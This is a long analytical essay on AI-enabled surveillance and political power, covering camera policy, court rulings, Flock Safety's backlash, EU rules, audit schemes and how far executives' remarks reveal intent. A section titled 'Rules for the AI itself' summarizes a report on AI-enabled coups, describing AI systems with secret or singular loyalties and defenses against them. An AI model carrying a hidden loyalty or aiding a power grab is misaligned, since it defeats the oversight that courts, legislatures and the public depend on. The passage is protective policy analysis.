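In 2005 New York police arrested 17-year-old Erik Crespo over an elevator shooting that a surveillance camera had recorded. Schneier's 2008 essay *Privacy and Power* recounts how Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective, Christopher Perino, later swore that he had never questioned Crespo. After the defense produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of 15, and Perino faced a perjury indictment.

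The elevator camera caught the suspect, Crespo, whose own MP3 recording exposed the detective. Crespo could use that recording because he had it himself. If the police had held the only copy, his lawyer might never have heard it. Police normally keep body camera footage, which may be one reason the cameras made no detectable difference in Washington.

Schneier thinks police should record all interrogations and that defendants should have a right to the recordings. This is a strong case for recording officers and keeping copies outside the department, but it isn't a reason to record everyone else.

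### Letting everyone watch

Brin would go much further and open the cameras to everybody. He imagines two cities of the near future, both with a camera on every lamppost and almost no street crime. In one, only the police can watch the footage. In the other, any citizen can use a wristwatch television to view any camera, including those in the police control room, to make sure that officers are looking for violent crime "and only crime". An officer who arrests a shoplifter there follows the rules carefully because strangers may be watching her.

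He calls this "reciprocal transparency". His case depends on the claim that no law can stop the spread of cameras. He argues that they will become so small and cheap that the rich and powerful will have them whatever the law says, and a ban would only keep them from everyone else. He also thinks that criticism is the one reliable cure for error, and that leaders avoid it whenever they can.

Schneier replies that equal disclosure doesn't help people who have unequal power. A police officer who learns a driver's name can search databases, open a file on him or put him on a watchlist. A driver who learns the officer's name can do very little. Schneier suggests thinking of a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them. Suppose the driver's exponent is 1 and the officer's is 2, and each goes from knowing two facts about the other to knowing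 four. The value of the driver's knowledge rises from 2 to 4, and the officer's from 4 to 16. The gap between them grows from 2 to 12, even though both disclosed the same amount.

In a later reply, *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, Brin argues that free societies have relied on mutual openness for two hundred years. A commenter on Schneier's essay gave a more practical defense. In Brin's city, the driver could look up every search the officer had ever run and report any pattern of abuse. That would give the driver leverage if someone was willing to discipline the officer. Another commenter objected that officers could still keep a secret list on paper.

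A further weakness of Brin's plan is that ordinary people can threaten one another too. The woman who stayed away from a march because of her employer would be no safer in Brin's second city, where the employer could watch the march from his desk and a violent ex-husband could follow her home. Brin asks whether convicted felons should have access, and whether anyone should be allowed to scan a crowd for a particular face, but he doesn't answer either question in the chapter. Reciprocal transparency would spread the power to watch among more people, but it could make the chilling effect worse.

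A city can adopt the better part of the idea by keeping the footage closed and publishing who searched the system, when, and for what kind of crime, without naming the people they searched for. Schneier takes a similar position. He favors cameras on the police, and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, because they reduce the difference in power between officials and the public.

### Preventing a catastrophe

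The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the most far-reaching argument. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that destroys civilization by default, such as a weapon of mass destruction that people could build at home. The hypothesis is roughly that, at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless it has left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from acting, the world can't reliably solve its shared problems, and people have widely differing motives.

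Ordinary policing would not be enough. Suppose ten million people could build such a weapon, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of trying in any given year. That makes one attempt a year on average, and a 63 percent chance of at least one. If the police stop 99 percent of attempts, the risk falls to about 1 percent a year, but the risk over a century is still 63 percent. To bring the risk for the whole century down to 1 percent, they would have to stop 99.99 percent of attempts.

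To illustrate what this might take, Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras pointing in several directions. The tags would send their data to "freedom centers", where AI would monitor it, according to Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper. Bostrom told Cherwell that his article "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but works out what protection against such technologies would require. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an online debate about the article, quotes a passage saying that the strength of this reason for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Bostrom also discusses the system's dangers.

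*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an online essay, questions Bostrom's premises, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that nobody has to assume technology will keep advancing without safeguards. The number of people who have the means to cause one matters just as much as the number who want to. If governments controlled the necessary materials so tightly that only a thousand people could build the weapon, the risk over a century would be 1 percent even with no surveillance of the public. Such controls would fail if the ingredients were as common as sand, the case that worries Bostrom most.

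Whoever ran the freedom centers could also watch judges, journalists and rival politicians. A system that could stop almost any small group from secretly building a weapon could stop the same group from organizing an opposition party. Bostrom has in mind acts that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose, but the cameras would work equally well against acts that only the government opposed. If a world government watched everyone, there would be nobody outside it to inspect it.

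His argument gives little support to the systems that Ellison and Langley sell. A license plate reader, for example, can't detect what happens inside a basement laboratory. If the hypothesis is right, the most urgent things to watch are dangerous materials and the places that handle them, which would mean watching far fewer people than monitoring a city's streets does.

### Searching only after a serious crime

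Tokson wants American courts to use the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, to limit automated policing before it becomes established. He wants them to assume that police will use it everywhere and aggressively. Under his proposal, police could view recorded video only after someone had reported a crime, and only video of the places and people obviously involved. Courts or lawmakers could also restrict searches to serious crimes and forbid AI systems from generating their own crime reports.

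These rules are meant to prevent selective punishment. Police could no longer keep a file of traffic violations on every activist, because nobody would have reported the offenses and software would not be allowed to. They also could not search footage of a peaceful march to see who was there. But if someone committed an assault at the edge of the march, a court would have to decide whether "obviously involved" meant only the attacker or everyone nearby.

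Tokson proposes separate rules for police robots. Because a robot is property, he would never let it use deadly force to defend itself. If deadly force were needed to protect a civilian, a human operator should normally direct it. He would also sharply limit robots' use of lesser force. Courts let officers make some searches for their own safety, such as pat-downs for weapons, and he wants those rules revised to restrict what robots may search. These rules keep someone in the chain of command who can refuse an order, as the soldiers in Seoul did.

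### Baltimore's planes

Tokson would not require a full warrant, based on probable cause about a particular person, for every search of camera footage. One federal appeals court has been stricter. In 2020 a private company working with Baltimore's police flew planes over the city during the day and photographed about 90 percent of it roughly once a second. People appeared only as dots, which analysts followed to and from the scenes of shootings, robberies and other serious crimes. The company kept the images for 45 days. The program met most of Tokson's conditions, since the police searched the images afterward and only for serious crimes.

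Community activists sued. A three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit upheld the program in November 2020. Some articles still cite that decision, but the full court reversed it in June 2021, by eight votes to seven, in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*. The majority held that police carry out a search when they access such data, because it lets them draw conclusions from the whole of a person's movements, and that accessing it without a warrant was unconstitutional. Although each person appears only as a dot, police can often work out who it is if the dot keeps returning to the same house.

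The ruling makes cheap monitoring less useful to an official who wants to look for opponents, because he must first persuade a judge. But Baltimore had already ended the flights, and the decision binds courts in only five states, from Maryland to South Carolina. It is also less certain that the ruling applies to plate readers, because they photograph a car at scattered points and don't follow it continuously. Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon (2026) warn in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* that Flock has built a system that can track dissenters and that the law hasn't caught up.

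### Keeping less

Rules about searching surveillance records protect people only while officials obey them, but even a later government that ignores the rules can't search records that have been deleted. Suppose a driver passes ten license plate readers a day. Under Flock's usual 30-day limit, the police have about 300 sightings of her car at any time. Under a one-year limit, they would have 3,650. If she announces that she is running for mayor, the incumbent's allies can look back over a month of her car's movements under the first limit, or a year under the second.

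New Hampshire goes much further, requiring police to delete a plate record within three minutes unless it matches a wanted vehicle. Officers can still get an alert when a stolen car passes, but they can't find out where a car was last Tuesday. The short limit makes the records much less useful for solving crimes, including thefts that the owner doesn't notice until morning. Keeping records for a few days would let police check them for most of those thefts while leaving little to search for political purposes.

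Deleting records doesn't prevent live tracking. An official who adds an opponent's plate to the hot list today will hear about every sighting from then on. A city that deletes its records after 30 days also can't delete copies that another agency has already downloaded.

### Europe's rules on live facial recognition

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has barred police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life, and to search for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

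Each use needs advance approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, police can start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and if they are turned down they must stop and delete the results. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use any of the exceptions. A European force that copied London's Croydon scheme would have to limit its watchlist to people in these categories.

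The rules protect safety in numbers, since police can't scan a lawful crowd as it gathers and pick out the organizers. But they can record the crowd and run the faces through software the next day. The Act classes such software as high-risk and requires police to get approval for a search within 48 hours. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. The Act also exempts national security, the reason a government is most likely to give for watching its opponents.

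### Boards and auditors

Someone outside the police needs to check that officers follow all of these rules. Tokson suggests local civilian boards that could decide which crimes AI may police, review complaints, and approve or reject whole programs. When software does the work, a police chief needs the consent of fewer people, and a board partly restores that check.

Los Angeles already has something similar in its Board of Police Commissioners, a civilian panel with its own inspector general. In June 2026 the inspector general published an audit of the city's 2,000 plate readers. R Street Institute reports that over two months the cameras produced 337 correct alerts about stolen cars. In another 161 cases, officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly, but the car turned out not to be stolen. Almost a third of these alerts pointed to innocent drivers. The list of stolen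 cars was presumably wrong, so better cameras would not fix the problem, and the city might not have known about it without an audit.

However, the mayor appoints the commissioners, so a board like this is better at restraining a careless police department than a mayor who wants to misuse it.

*Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a surveillance system that depends less on the goodwill of officials. Its designer is Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan. A city runs its own cameras and AI, but an independent body called the Recorder controls which results leave the system. Before a result is released, the operator must declare which cameras and hours it covers and what it is for. The Recorder checks the declaration against the law and writes its decision in a log that nobody can secretly alter. The Recorder can't use the system to watch people because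 it can't see the footage.

An operator could still lie, for instance by claiming to be looking for a missing child. Fujii proposes unannounced audits that compare the operator's declaration with what the operator released. He told Zorz that the expected loss from getting caught should exceed the expected benefit of misuse, which is Bentham's condition (*p* × *L* greater than *G*) applied to the inspector.

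Random audits would catch repeated abuse much more reliably than a single improper search. Suppose auditors examine one search in 100. A police chief who looks up his ex-girlfriend 600 times, as one in Georgia reportedly did, has a 99.8 percent chance of having at least one of those searches examined. An aide who looks up a rival candidate's car once has a 1 percent chance. Auditors who want to catch the aide would have to examine every search for a politician, journalist or judge.

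Fujii acknowledges other gaps. An operator who gets around the Recorder leaves no entry in the log, the Recorder could fall under the influence of the officials it oversees, and the system would enforce even unjust rules. He also doubts that public approval means much by itself. He tested 11 streetlight cameras in an area with 2,218 households, and residents gave positive opinions. But by his own standard, they accept the cameras only if they also haven't changed their routes, what they read or say, or which meetings they attend. The test didn't measure any of these.

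### Rules for the AI itself

Boards and courts could do little about an AI system that secretly worked for someone else. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends measures for developers and governments that match the three risks it identifies:

- **Singular loyalty:** Developers should train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Governments should set rules for how officials and the military may use AI, so that no leader can demand personal obedience from it.
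- **Secret loyalty:** Developers should let outside experts inspect their systems for hidden loyalties and should protect them against tampering, including by their own senior staff.
- **Exclusive access:** Developers should share their most capable systems with several institutions, such as courts and legislatures as well as the executive, and disclose what those systems can do.

If a legislature's investigators had access to AI as good as the president's, they could search a federal camera network's logs for political targeting, even though no human staff could read those logs in full. But they would also need the logs, and a president who controlled the network could refuse to provide them. The measures for AI developers therefore depend on the older safeguards. These measures also do nothing about simple plate-reading software, which cannot refuse a request.

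### The backlash against Flock

In 2026 many American cities chose the simplest safeguard and turned cameras off. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) cites a count by Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, of 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock's cameras since 2021. Of these, 165 dropped them in the first eight months of 2026, including 90 in August. Their reasons included cost, misuse by officers and the sharing of data between agencies. In November San Diego's council voted unanimously to shut off its Flock cameras, according to *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026), from the campaign site DeFlock The USA. Lincoln Park, a suburb of Detroit, covered its cameras with black plastic bags while the council considered what to do.

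Counts of the localities that have cancelled Flock Safety contracts differ. Curl (2026), in *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*, cites the American Civil Liberties Union's figure of more than 55 in the year to July, and links the cancellations to fears that federal immigration officials could use the data. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* lists 214, but that total includes suspensions and contracts that cities declined to renew, so some of the 214 may resume using Flock.

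Even the higher count, 214, is only about 4 percent of the more than 5,000 communities that Flock told TechSpot used its products. According to R Street Institute, 122,000 plate readers of all makes are still running nationwide. Flock also said that in 2026 it had gained about ten new cities for every one that didn't renew. With 165 losses, that would mean about 1,650 new customers in eight months, but Flock did not give a number and may count losses differently.

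Flock has since run into serious trouble. Primack (2026) reports in *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* that the company had about 1,600 employees before voluntary departures in October cut its workforce by 18 percent. The layoffs announced on December 2 would leave around 950, about 40 percent fewer than two months earlier.

In 1998, Brin thought it was already too late to stop the cameras. The cancellations show that a city council can still remove them, at least when they are on public poles under a contract. But some cities that drop Flock buy from its rivals, which privacy experts consider no better, according to *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (Diaz, 2026). Changing suppliers reduces Flock's power without reducing that of the police.

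#### Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Department let its agreement with Flock Safety expire on July 11, 2026. The department objected to the terms on how Flock collected and used the data, and had asked the company to reconsider them, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LAPD ending agreement with surveillance company Flock Safety* (2026). Three days later, the police commissioners approved suspending the cameras until there was more oversight and public input, according to *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026).

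The department was bargaining with Flock, although headlines presented this as a break with the company. Its chief information officer, Dean Gialamas, said it wanted stronger protections for the data (Police1's *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections* (2026)), and *LAPD Seeks New Flock Safety Deal After Data-Sharing Concerns* (2026) reports that it was seeking a new deal by July 15. The department gave up little by letting the contract expire, because Flock had only dozens of cameras in the city, out of the roughly 2,000 plate readers that the inspector general audited. A small town that depends on Flock alone has less power to demand better terms because it can't walk away as easily.

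#### What cities lose

Flock's defenders say cities are giving up a tool that works. The company told critics that some cities had removed cameras "not because the technology failed" but because arguments over data sharing and federal enforcement had strained public trust. In their email about the layoffs, Langley and his cofounder Paige Todd wrote that they hear thanks from a crime victim every day.

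The best evidence for this reply is the study by Mourtgos and Adams, in which car thefts fell by about 11 percent after police switched on their first plate reader. If that result holds, in a city that would have 1,000 car thefts a year without plate readers, removing them could mean about 110 more stolen cars a year, a real loss for the owners. But the study measured what happened when plate readers were switched on, and thefts may not return to their old level when a city takes them down. Police can also still ask shops and residents for video.

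Stricter rules would preserve much of this benefit. An officer can recover a stolen car with a hot-list alert and a few days of records, without sharing the data nationwide or letting colleagues search it for no stated reason. According to Primack, Flock plans to put more resources into preventing abuse of its plate readers and to launch a product for this soon. Such a product could flag suspicious searches, but it won't stop a police chief from running them if he alone receives the alerts.

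## What do the executives' statements prove?

Flock, which is losing customers, has promised to prevent abuse of its plate readers. Anyone who discounts that promise because Flock has a commercial motive should also discount Ellison's remark about citizens on their "best behavior", since he was also selling something. Some scholars still treat such statements as evidence of what technology executives want, but the main research on AI and concentrated power makes little or no use of them.

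### Readings of Ellison's remark

Few scholars have written directly about Ellison's remark. The main exception is *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, a *Guardian* article by Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney that Citizen Lab (2026) announced on July 8. Schneier and Penney argue that AI surveillance is ostensibly for public safety but that "the real aim is often social control". They then quote Ellison's sentence about citizens and conclude, "The chilling effects are the point."

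They claim that surveillance discourages lawful behavior and that its promoters want it to. Penney's research supports the first claim. The only statement of purpose they quote for the second is Ellison's. They leave out the sentence before it, in which he said the police would be on their best behavior too, and they wrongly call him Oracle's CEO.

Ellison clearly approved of constant recording, but someone who only hoped cameras would stop burglars could also have said that citizens would behave better. Out of context, his sentence is ambiguous enough that TechRadar could present it as a warning against surveillance.

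Schneier and Penney's larger argument is about the effects of surveillance and doesn't depend on Ellison's remark about citizens. They point out that same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were once both illegal and widely considered immoral. In their view, attitudes changed only because a counterculture could experiment with them while they were still illegal. A system that caught every violation might have stopped the experimentation before it changed anyone's mind.

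### Readings of Palantir's manifesto

Common Dreams collected several reactions to Palantir's 22-point manifesto, including one from Cas Mudde, a Dutch political scientist who studies authoritarianism. Mudde called the manifesto "one of the scariest things I have seen in a while" and read it as a call for a world dominated by an authoritarian United States and run by surveillance companies. He urged European countries to stop relying on Palantir.

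A manifesto is better evidence of a company's views than a founder's remark near the end of a question session. Palantir chose the words of its manifesto in advance and published them under its own name. But none of the points Moynihan quotes calls for ending elections or ignoring courts, so Mudde had to infer the authoritarianism. The writer John Ganz, who read the whole book behind the manifesto, made a similar inference. Moynihan quotes him as saying that it proposes "some kind of merger or acquisition" of the government by Silicon Valley.

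Moynihan, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, says people should take such manifestos "seriously, if not literally". He says that before Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency helped eliminate whole federal agencies, Musk's posts on X were the best guide to what it would do. He adds that the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto also predicted an attack on government services.

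These are good reasons to pay attention, but Moynihan chose both examples after seeing what happened. To find out how well manifestos predict conduct, someone would also have to count the ones that came to nothing, such as Ellison's plan for a national identity card.

Moynihan also gives a reason for caution, calling Palantir's worldview and business model "impossible to separate". Karp's politics have changed too. He once said his biggest fear was fascism, and he later donated to Trump, under whose second administration Palantir began to receive billion-dollar contracts. "Being unpopular pays the bills," he told a biographer. If an executive's stated views shift with his customers, they are a poor guide to what he would do with power of his own.

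Naudé argues that some billionaires dislike democracy for ideological as well as financial reasons, and cites Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, who said in 2009, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." Thiel's statement is stronger evidence of political views than Ellison's remark because it is about democracy and wouldn't help sell software. But the statement includes no plan to act on this belief, and it isn't evidence of what Ellison or Langley thinks.

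### Research that doesn't rely on statements

Researchers who study how AI could concentrate power mostly base their arguments on what the systems can do and who would benefit. Forethought, for example, argues that heads of state and AI executives would want AI systems that obey them, "quite apart from any intentions they might have to seize power". An executive may want obedient software because it gets more work done.

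Tokson bases his case on cheaper monitoring, smaller police forces and machines that follow orders, and never mentions what technology executives say. *Privacy in Authoritarian Times* (2026), by the legal scholar Daniel Solove, starts from the detailed files that thousands of companies already keep on people.

In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues point to AI systems' ability to take in data on whole populations, predict what people will do, act on the predictions in real time, and conceal how they reached them. The paper adds that companies profit from meeting the state's demand for surveillance. But it sets aside the concentration of power in private companies, so it offers little support for claims about Ellison's or Karp's own power.

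Tokson quotes one statement of purpose, but it comes from a buyer of the technology. Chinese authorities have put facial recognition cameras in residential buildings, hotels and karaoke bars, and a police department in Fujian province said the goal was "controlling and managing people". This is much better evidence of intent than a vendor's prediction, because the police decide whom to watch.

The argument that AI surveillance concentrates power therefore doesn't depend on the executives' quotations. Critics could drop every one of them without weakening it.

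### From speech to intent

A remark is evidence of someone's intentions to the extent that a person with those intentions is more likely to make it than a person without them. Ellison sells databases, cloud computing and body cameras, so he would have good reason to praise surveillance to financial analysts whether or not he wanted political power.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 technology executives want to use surveillance to gain political power. If 60 percent of those 100 would publicly praise surveillance as Ellison did, and 40 percent of the other 900 would too, then 60 power seekers and 360 others would make the remark. The remark would therefore raise the estimated chance that an executive seeks power only from 10 percent to about 14 percent (60 ÷ 420).

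The same calculation shows how strong the evidence would have to be to justify more confidence:

| How many times likelier the evidence is from a power seeker | Chance that the executive seeks power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 14% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 81 | 90% |

Nobody has measured the real ratio, and a critic could argue that it is well above 1.5. The best argument for this is that Ellison's line about citizens did little to sell body cameras to the police, so a vendor interested only in sales might have left it out. But he was improvising, and people who improvise often say more than they need to make a sale.

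Silence isn't very reassuring either. In the same illustration, 40 power seekers and 540 others never make such a remark, so an executive who says nothing still has about a 7 percent chance of being a power seeker. An executive with serious ambitions might well keep quiet about them deliberately.

Ellison has also been saying similar things for more than twenty years. In a Canadian parliamentary committee, a speaker recalled that soon after September 11 he said people would have to give up only their "illusions of privacy", according to openparliament.ca. If four such statements were independent, and a power seeker were 1.5 times as likely as someone else to make each one, a power seeker would be about five times as likely to make all four (1.5^4), which would raise the 10 percent to 36 percent.

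Ellison's four statements aren't independent, because he had databases to sell each time, and this could explain all of them. His consistency is good evidence that he sincerely favors wide data collection, but much weaker evidence that he wants to rule anyone.

Executives who often speak in public are likely to say something alarming eventually. Suppose a power seeker has a 6 percent chance of making an alarming remark at each appearance, and anyone else has a 4 percent chance. After 50 appearances, about 95 percent of the power seekers and 87 percent of the others will have made at least one. If a critic knows only that an executive has made at least one such remark in 50 appearances, the estimated chance that the executive is a power seeker should rise from 10 percent to only about 11 percent.

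### What the statements show better

The statements are better evidence of what vendors think buyers want. Ellison volunteered the surveillance passage to financial analysts, so he presumably expected them to see a business in it, as Hetzner did. Flock offers to "eliminate crime" because it believes towns will pay for that. Vendors can misjudge their customers, as Ellison did with his identity card.

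Some statements also show which uses a company has in mind. For example, Siminoff emailed Ring's employees about using its features to "zero out crime". He had little reason to mislead his staff about the company's direction, and outsiders can check the statement against the features Ring releases. Ellison's plans are harder to assess because he mixed a body camera that Oracle already sold with school cameras and drones, and he didn't say when Oracle would supply those or whether it had customers for them.

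The statements also show what an executive can say in public without losing much business. By the time Fortune (2025) revived Ellison's remark a year later, Oracle had won OpenAI as a major customer and gained President Trump's backing for its role in TikTok. The remark evidently had not deterred either of them.

Oracle sells mainly to companies and governments, so most people who disliked what Ellison said had nothing to cancel, and a lack of cancellations wouldn't show that the public agreed with him. Ring sells to households, and it responded to the leak of Siminoff's email with repeated reassurances. The comparison suggests that a remark about surveillance harms a vendor more when the people it might offend are also the vendor's customers.

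### Does the vendor's intent matter?

People often object that a vendor's motives hardly matter, because a system that can track a burglar can also track a dissident, whoever built it. In *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, Ferguson (2022) considers whether society should trust the police with surveillance technology, ban it or regulate it. He assumes that a tyrant will one day control the technology and asks what would restrain that person. Under this test, the same restraints are needed whether Ellison means well and is only selling a product or wants such power himself.

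The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian reaches a similar conclusion in *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). He argues that data never stays limited to the innocent purpose it was collected for. One of his examples is that American immigration authorities are using medical and financial information that people gave the government under a promise of privacy. He also thinks the desire to surveil is about power rather than party, so a change of government won't remove it.

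Sania and colleagues' comparison of six systems gives this reply some support. Officials or vendors justified four of the systems by citing public safety or law enforcement: Flock's plate readers, British police vans with facial recognition, an Israeli system for selecting military targets, and the Xinjiang police platform. If people give the same justification for an American plate reader and a system used to detain Uyghurs, no one can use it to tell the two apart.

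Moscow's Sfera had the even more innocent purpose of speeding up fare payments on the metro. By 2022 the authorities had used it to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Past protesters also reported that police arrested them before major holidays, when no protest had begun.

Amsterdam, by contrast, shut down SlimmeCheck, the system it had built to detect welfare fraud, after a series of audits. The city had found in testing that the system was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who weren't Dutch citizens. So surveillance systems don't all end in abuse, but in both cities the outcome depended on the institutions in charge, not on what anyone had promised at the start.

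Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes AI as a "power-enhancing technology" that can help people who want more democracy as well as those who want to centralize control. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*, Tokson argues that AI policing tends to concentrate power whoever runs it, but that the worst abuses happen when it is "in the wrong hands". On this view, the intentions of a police chief or president matter much more than those of the company that sold the cameras.

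The vendor's intent matters more if the product could secretly serve the vendor, as an AI system with a secret loyalty would. Intent also affects whether the vendor builds safeguards that its customers haven't asked for.

An executive's past statements may be of little help in predicting whether they would seize power. Forethought suggests that leaders might consider doing so only once they see a clear opportunity. If so, a sincere statement today could be wrong in ten years, and it is safer to prevent the opportunity from arising.

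### Evidence that would weigh more

Most of what surveillance vendors do to spread their products also makes money, so it doesn't show whether they want power or profit. The most revealing evidence would come from cases where the two conflict. For instance, a vendor that accepted a lower price in return for the right to search its customers' footage would be giving up money for control.

Contracts are an obvious source of evidence because they can settle who owns the recordings, who may search them and whether the vendor can shut the system off. But the public information about them mostly concerns their number and value. Barez and colleagues report that Ring had more than 1,300 partnerships with American police before it paused its portal for police requests in 2024, and that Palantir's public contracts in Europe grew from tens of millions of euros in 2016 to hundreds of millions in 2024.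 These figures show how involved the companies are in government but not what they want from it, and trade secret law often hides the technical details.

A product's design can reveal its makers' intentions better than their statements do. Schneier and Penney describe a Chinese man, Lao Duan, who lost his job, couldn't repay his loans and ended up on a blacklist. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognized him at a major intersection, and an electronic billboard displayed his face, name and identity number with a message that he was untrustworthy. The billboard did nothing to help the police find him, so its designers must have meant to shame him or warn others.

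By the same reasoning, the most informative part of Ellison's talk may be his description of the body camera, which keeps recording after an officer asks for privacy. Oracle chose this design when it could have made a camera that turned off.

According to Naked Capitalism's *Larry Ellison’s Dark Vision for OUR Future* (2025), Oracle agreed in 2024 to pay $115 million to settle a class action over files it had compiled on people's purchases, movements, income and political views. One of its databases included a German man's €10 bet on a video game match. More than 3.2 million people filed claims, and eligible members received about $25 each. Because Oracle settled without a trial, the case doesn't establish that the company broke the law. The files are still stronger evidence than the 2024 remark of how Oracle treats information about the public, but selling data to advertisers would explain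 them just as well as political ambition would.

Lobbying records would help if they showed what the vendors asked for. Naudé cites an analysis that found six technology companies, including Meta and Alphabet, spent $61.5 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and employed nearly 300 lobbyists, or about one for every two members of Congress. But the six don't include Oracle, Palantir, Flock or Amazon, which owns Ring, and the total doesn't show which bills the money was for. A record of a camera company opposing independent audits of police searches would be more useful, especially if the audits would have cost the company nothing.

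Executives' purchases can also be informative. Liberal Currents' *Welcome to Gilded Age 2.0* makes a case against Ellison without mentioning his surveillance remark. It reports that he supplied $6 billion of the $8 billion in financing for the merger that put his son in charge of Paramount, and that the government approved the deal only after CBS had settled a dispute with Trump over its election coverage. Financing the merger was a much larger commitment than making a remark, though a father might back his son's business for many reasons.

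The tools governments acquire are better evidence of how they will use surveillance than vendors' predictions are. Tech Policy Press reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the American agency that carries out deportations, has added 24 AI applications, including tools for reviewing social media and data from mobile devices.

Moynihan judges Palantir by how it behaves under pressure. Karp has cited the company's refusal to work with China and Russia as evidence that it puts principles before profits. Moynihan is skeptical, because a firm that did security work for America's main adversaries could hardly expect to win American government contracts. The refusal probably loses Palantir little money, so a company with no principles would also have refused.

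Anthropic took a much greater risk when it rejected the Pentagon's terms. A risky refusal can still have a commercial motive, such as attracting customers who distrust the government, but far fewer companies would make one just for show. Moynihan writes that Palantir will deserve more credit when it gets into a similar fight with the US government.
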